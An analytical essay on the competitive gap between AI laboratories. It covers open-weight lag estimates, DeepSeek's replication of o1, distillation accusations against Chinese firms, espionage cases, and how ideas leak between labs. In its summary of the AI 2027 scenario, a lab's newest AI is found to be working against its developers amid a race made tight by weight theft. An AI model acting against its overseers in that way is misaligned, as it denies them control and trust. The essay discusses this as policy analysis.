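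| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open-weight models lag furthest behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. If so, its estimate of the lag is too short. The gap does not seem to be closing. Epoch's average rose slightly between its two studies, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

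### The American laboratories and their unreleased models

The three leading American laboratories were much closer to one another, at least in their public models. On Epoch's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 six weeks after that. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each score, so the laboratories were weeks, or perhaps two months, apart.

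Those figures leave out Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic initially gave only to selected organisations. Laboratories hold models back for safety or commercial reasons, and this makes the real lead hard to calculate. It equals

gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

By Cottier's estimates, GPT-3's lead was 14 months, which is the 19 months between the two models' announcements, plus the 7 months GPT-3 was kept private beforehand, minus the 12 months for the follower's model. Today outsiders seldom know either delay. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for five months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory releases its own after one month, a four-month gap between releases means an actual lead of eight months.

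In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity of 13 of the company's models as they stood before their final stages of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The disclosure gave rivals intelligence on OpenAI's capabilities, but not the technology itself.

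Recent progress appears to have been rapid. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pointed out a further gap between GPT-6.2, the last released model on the chart, and an unreleased model also shown there.

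Anthropic published a curve twelve days after OpenAI, but the two companies test their models on different text, so the curves cannot show which is ahead. An unreleased model is not necessarily better than a rival's public one. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's best public models may speed up engineering more than OpenAI's internal ones. Anthropic states in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories.

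### How DeepSeek matched o1

In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said o1 had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It did not publish the details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published the weights and a description of its method. Epoch AI put R1's cost at one-thirtieth of o1's.

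The central idea turned out to be fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a capable language model problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it for correct answers. A follower that already had such a model, the chips and good engineers mainly needed to know that the approach was worth pursuing, and OpenAI had announced that it was. Bostrom had expected such news to help followers.

DeepSeek's rediscovery may not have been fully independent. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper later that year, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its training data contained some. Both accounts could be partly true, since the web by then contained a good deal of text generated by OpenAI's models.

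R1 also shows how much benchmarks can overstate a follower's progress. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. On this view, Chinese models succeeded in practice about 18 months after R1's celebrated test results.

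### Accusations of distillation

Since then the accusations have become more specific. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

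More accusations followed:

- In June, Anthropic accused operators connected with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, wrote that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from their newspaper, the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.
- In July, a White House technology official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, has the details).
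- In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported.

China responded to the July accusation by saying that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Some of the researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) saw no good evidence for the charge and pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. In September, China's commerce ministry called similar American allegations groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

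The two sides disagree partly about what happened and partly about whether it was wrong. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses its own models, but complains that the accounts were fraudulent and broke its terms of service. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard practice begins. Anthropic's evidence is largely account records that outsiders cannot check, and the company has a commercial interest in limiting what its rivals can do. But its claims are detailed, and the ministry's defence of distillation as normal practice does not address the charge about the accounts.

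Stanford's Alpaca had needed 52,000 examples, and DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach several smaller models to reason. By these standards, 150,000 exchanges could improve a particular skill and 13 million could improve many, but neither could replace the trillions of words from which a large model first learns language and facts. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only about six weeks before Kratsios spoke, so Moonshot could have used it for at most the last part of Kimi K3's training.

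Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted, but does not estimate how many months they gained. Epoch's estimate of the average lag was no shorter in early 2026 than over the previous three years, so any increase in distillation has not visibly narrowed the gap, though it might have stopped the gap from widening.

A distiller also has to wait until it can use the leader's model, so in the earlier formula for the usable lead (the smaller of U and d + b), d includes all the time a laboratory keeps a model to itself. Withholding a model therefore protects against distillation but not against someone copying the weights.

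### Staff moves and theft

Hiring can help a company that already has the chips. In mid-2025, after a disappointing model release, Meta set up a new laboratory under Alexandr Wang and recruited many researchers from its rivals. Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The laboratory's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, less than 3 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Meta also spent heavily on computing, so it is unclear how much of this recovery came from what the recruits knew. But the recruits could legally bring their research taste, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* had identified as one of the hardest things to steal.

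The known cases of theft are more modest than the ones early writers feared. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had stolen files describing Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in data centres. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that an intruder had read internal discussions at OpenAI in 2023 but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

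None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model, but insiders and intruders did obtain the kind of material that helps a follower with engineering. Victims do not always report such incidents promptly. OpenAI, for example, did not make the 2023 intrusion public at the time.

### Aschenbrenner's warning and the stolen model in "AI 2027"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI at the time of the intrusion, told its board that the company was not doing enough to keep foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he soon published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that revived the older literature's worry about theft. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. His example was the Gulf War of 1991. He thought a technological lead of 20 to 30 years had let the American-led coalition destroy a large army while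 losing 292 soldiers.

Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years, Western laboratories' better algorithms might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he also thought China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". It had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he considered American laboratories' security so weak that infiltrating them would be trivial. If China instead stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, he thought it could start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, finish it first.

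To see what such a theft would be worth in time, suppose that a follower's computing power grows fourfold every year. Without the algorithms, it would need

log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and 3.3 years to make up for a hundredfold one. Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to have time to stop for safety work, perhaps for six months. A two-year lead would allow this and a two-month lead would not.

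*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, describes a similar theft. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Chinese intelligence has long been stealing algorithmic secrets, but it expects only one chance to steal the weights and has to decide when to take it. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. By the autumn DeepCent is only two months behind.

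That small gap shapes the story's central decision, when OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest AI is working against it and has to choose between pausing and staying ahead. By this point the AI is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so two months amounts to more than eight years at the old pace. The scenario combines the two halves of Kokotajlo's earlier argument. The theft makes the race close enough to discourage caution, but DeepCent has too few chips to keep up with an accelerating leader.

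Critics questioned the conclusions more than the danger of theft. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with Aschenbrenner that laboratories should make security a high priority, but thought he greatly underestimated the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. If Bensinger is right, a longer American lead helps only when the leader uses it to stop development. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objected that in *AI 2027* the leading AI becomes vastly more powerful while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He worried that readers would conclude that one country or company should dominate, when it might be safer to spread defensive technology widely. His objection is close to Hanson's 2008 argument that leaks prevent domination.

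Since 2024, the American advantage in algorithms that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect seems largely to have gone, at least as measured by benchmarks. That fits his forecast, although no court or government has shown that anybody broke in to take it. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and tentatively puts OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scored only 2 points lower with about a tenth of the computing power. If American algorithms had still been ten times as efficient, Moonshot should have needed far more computing power than OpenAI.

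### What there is to steal

Recent disclosures suggest that ideas now account for much of the difference between laboratories. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, revealed that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

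Kaplan's figures also indicate that some of the valuable ideas are in the later stages of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The differences came mostly from reinforcement learning after the initial training, so a spy who took only the recipe for the initial training would miss much of what made the later models better.

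The laboratories act as if such knowledge were worth protecting. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Laboratories normally keep secret even the amount of computing power a model needs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that disclosing it was a competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

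Training a model now costs much less than working out how to train it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. Josh You of Epoch reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that went to serving customers, but some went to experiments that a thief with the finished training recipe would not have to repeat.

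This worried some people who had hoped to control AI by controlling chips. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) argued that if leading models need so little computing power, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reader replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so its largest ones may have used more.

Computing power still limits who can use a stolen idea, because some methods hardly help small projects. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group that stole this design would gain almost nothing, while a company like Moonshot could get most of the benefit.

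Researchers also need chips to find out which new ideas work. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

where labour includes the work of AIs. Suppose that a follower has a tenth of the leader's research labour and a quarter of its computing power. Its research then runs at 15 per cent of the leader's speed. If it steals the leader's AI and runs enough copies to match the leader's labour, that rises to 54 per cent. The theft makes the follower's research more than three times as fast, but the leader still pulls away from it. The real gain would be smaller, because the copies would take up some of the follower's chips.

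The formula also gives reason to doubt that AI alone explains Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR attributed 80 per cent of it to AI, but Tadepalli argued that once AI made research labour more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments too. Counting the extra computing power separately brings AI's share below half. If that is right, someone who stole Anthropic's models but lacked comparable chips would get less than half of the acceleration.

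### Two mathematical results and how ideas reach rivals

It can be hard to tell whether a second laboratory rediscovered an idea or the idea spread from the first, as two mathematical results show. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The problem is whether certain easily defined quantities are impractical to calculate with addition and multiplication. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both releases that month in the post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

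Two unconnected groups are very unlikely to solve a problem on the same day by chance after it has been open for more than 45 years. Most likely, both companies' AIs had become good enough at about the same time, and at least one company already had an unpublished proof when the other announced its own. News that a rival was close might also have prompted someone to try the problem or to publish sooner. The release dates do not show when either company found its proof, so we cannot use them to choose between these explanations.

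The people involved in the second case disagree about what happened. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The solution, which about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours, proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that Buckmaster was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says that nothing typed into it in the previous two months could have influenced its model. Live Science (2026) reported the dispute in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

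By Buckmaster's account, one promising direction reached OpenAI, but no stolen code or weights did, and OpenAI's agents did the rest in less than four days. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours amounts to about 100 years of continuous work. A hint is therefore much more useful to a laboratory that can assign so many agents to it. The time a follower needs to build on what it has learned (the earlier b) had shrunk to days, and a rival with enough agents may need only a sentence from Hanson's single page of insights.

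According to OpenAI, no idea leaked, and its agents found the method themselves. If so, keeping the method secret would have delayed them very little. Whether or not an idea leaked, a mathematician with a promising approach could no longer count on months to finish it. But Buckmaster and Alpöge kept an advantage on the harder version of the problem, and on 20 November they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down without any outside force.

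Ideas may spread more slowly within AI research than the example of mathematics suggests. A computer can check a proof, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and discard the failures cheaply. Testing a new way of training a large model may require an expensive experiment that takes weeks. Followers with plenty of agents but few chips would gain less from a hint about training than from one about a theorem.

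### Catching up without theft

A follower that matches the leader's benchmark scores may still be behind. The leader may have already replaced the matched model internally. The follower may also do worse on unfamiliar problems, as the longer lags on private benchmarks suggest, or struggle with the long tasks that customers need done. Epoch's four-month figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly the public can download a model of a given ability than of how far Moonshot is behind OpenAI's or Anthropic's best unreleased system.

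The measured lags already reflect any copying that has taken place. If the accusations of distillation are true, some of the followers' speed came from the leaders' models, and the followers might fall further behind if the leaders found a way to prevent distillation. Undetected theft would also shorten the measured lag, as spying did in Bostrom's Cold War table.

Theft can still do harm when rivals are able to catch up quickly by other means. A leader six months ahead of its closest rival has time for four months of safety work, but it has only about six weeks if the rival copies the weights after one month and has them running two weeks later.
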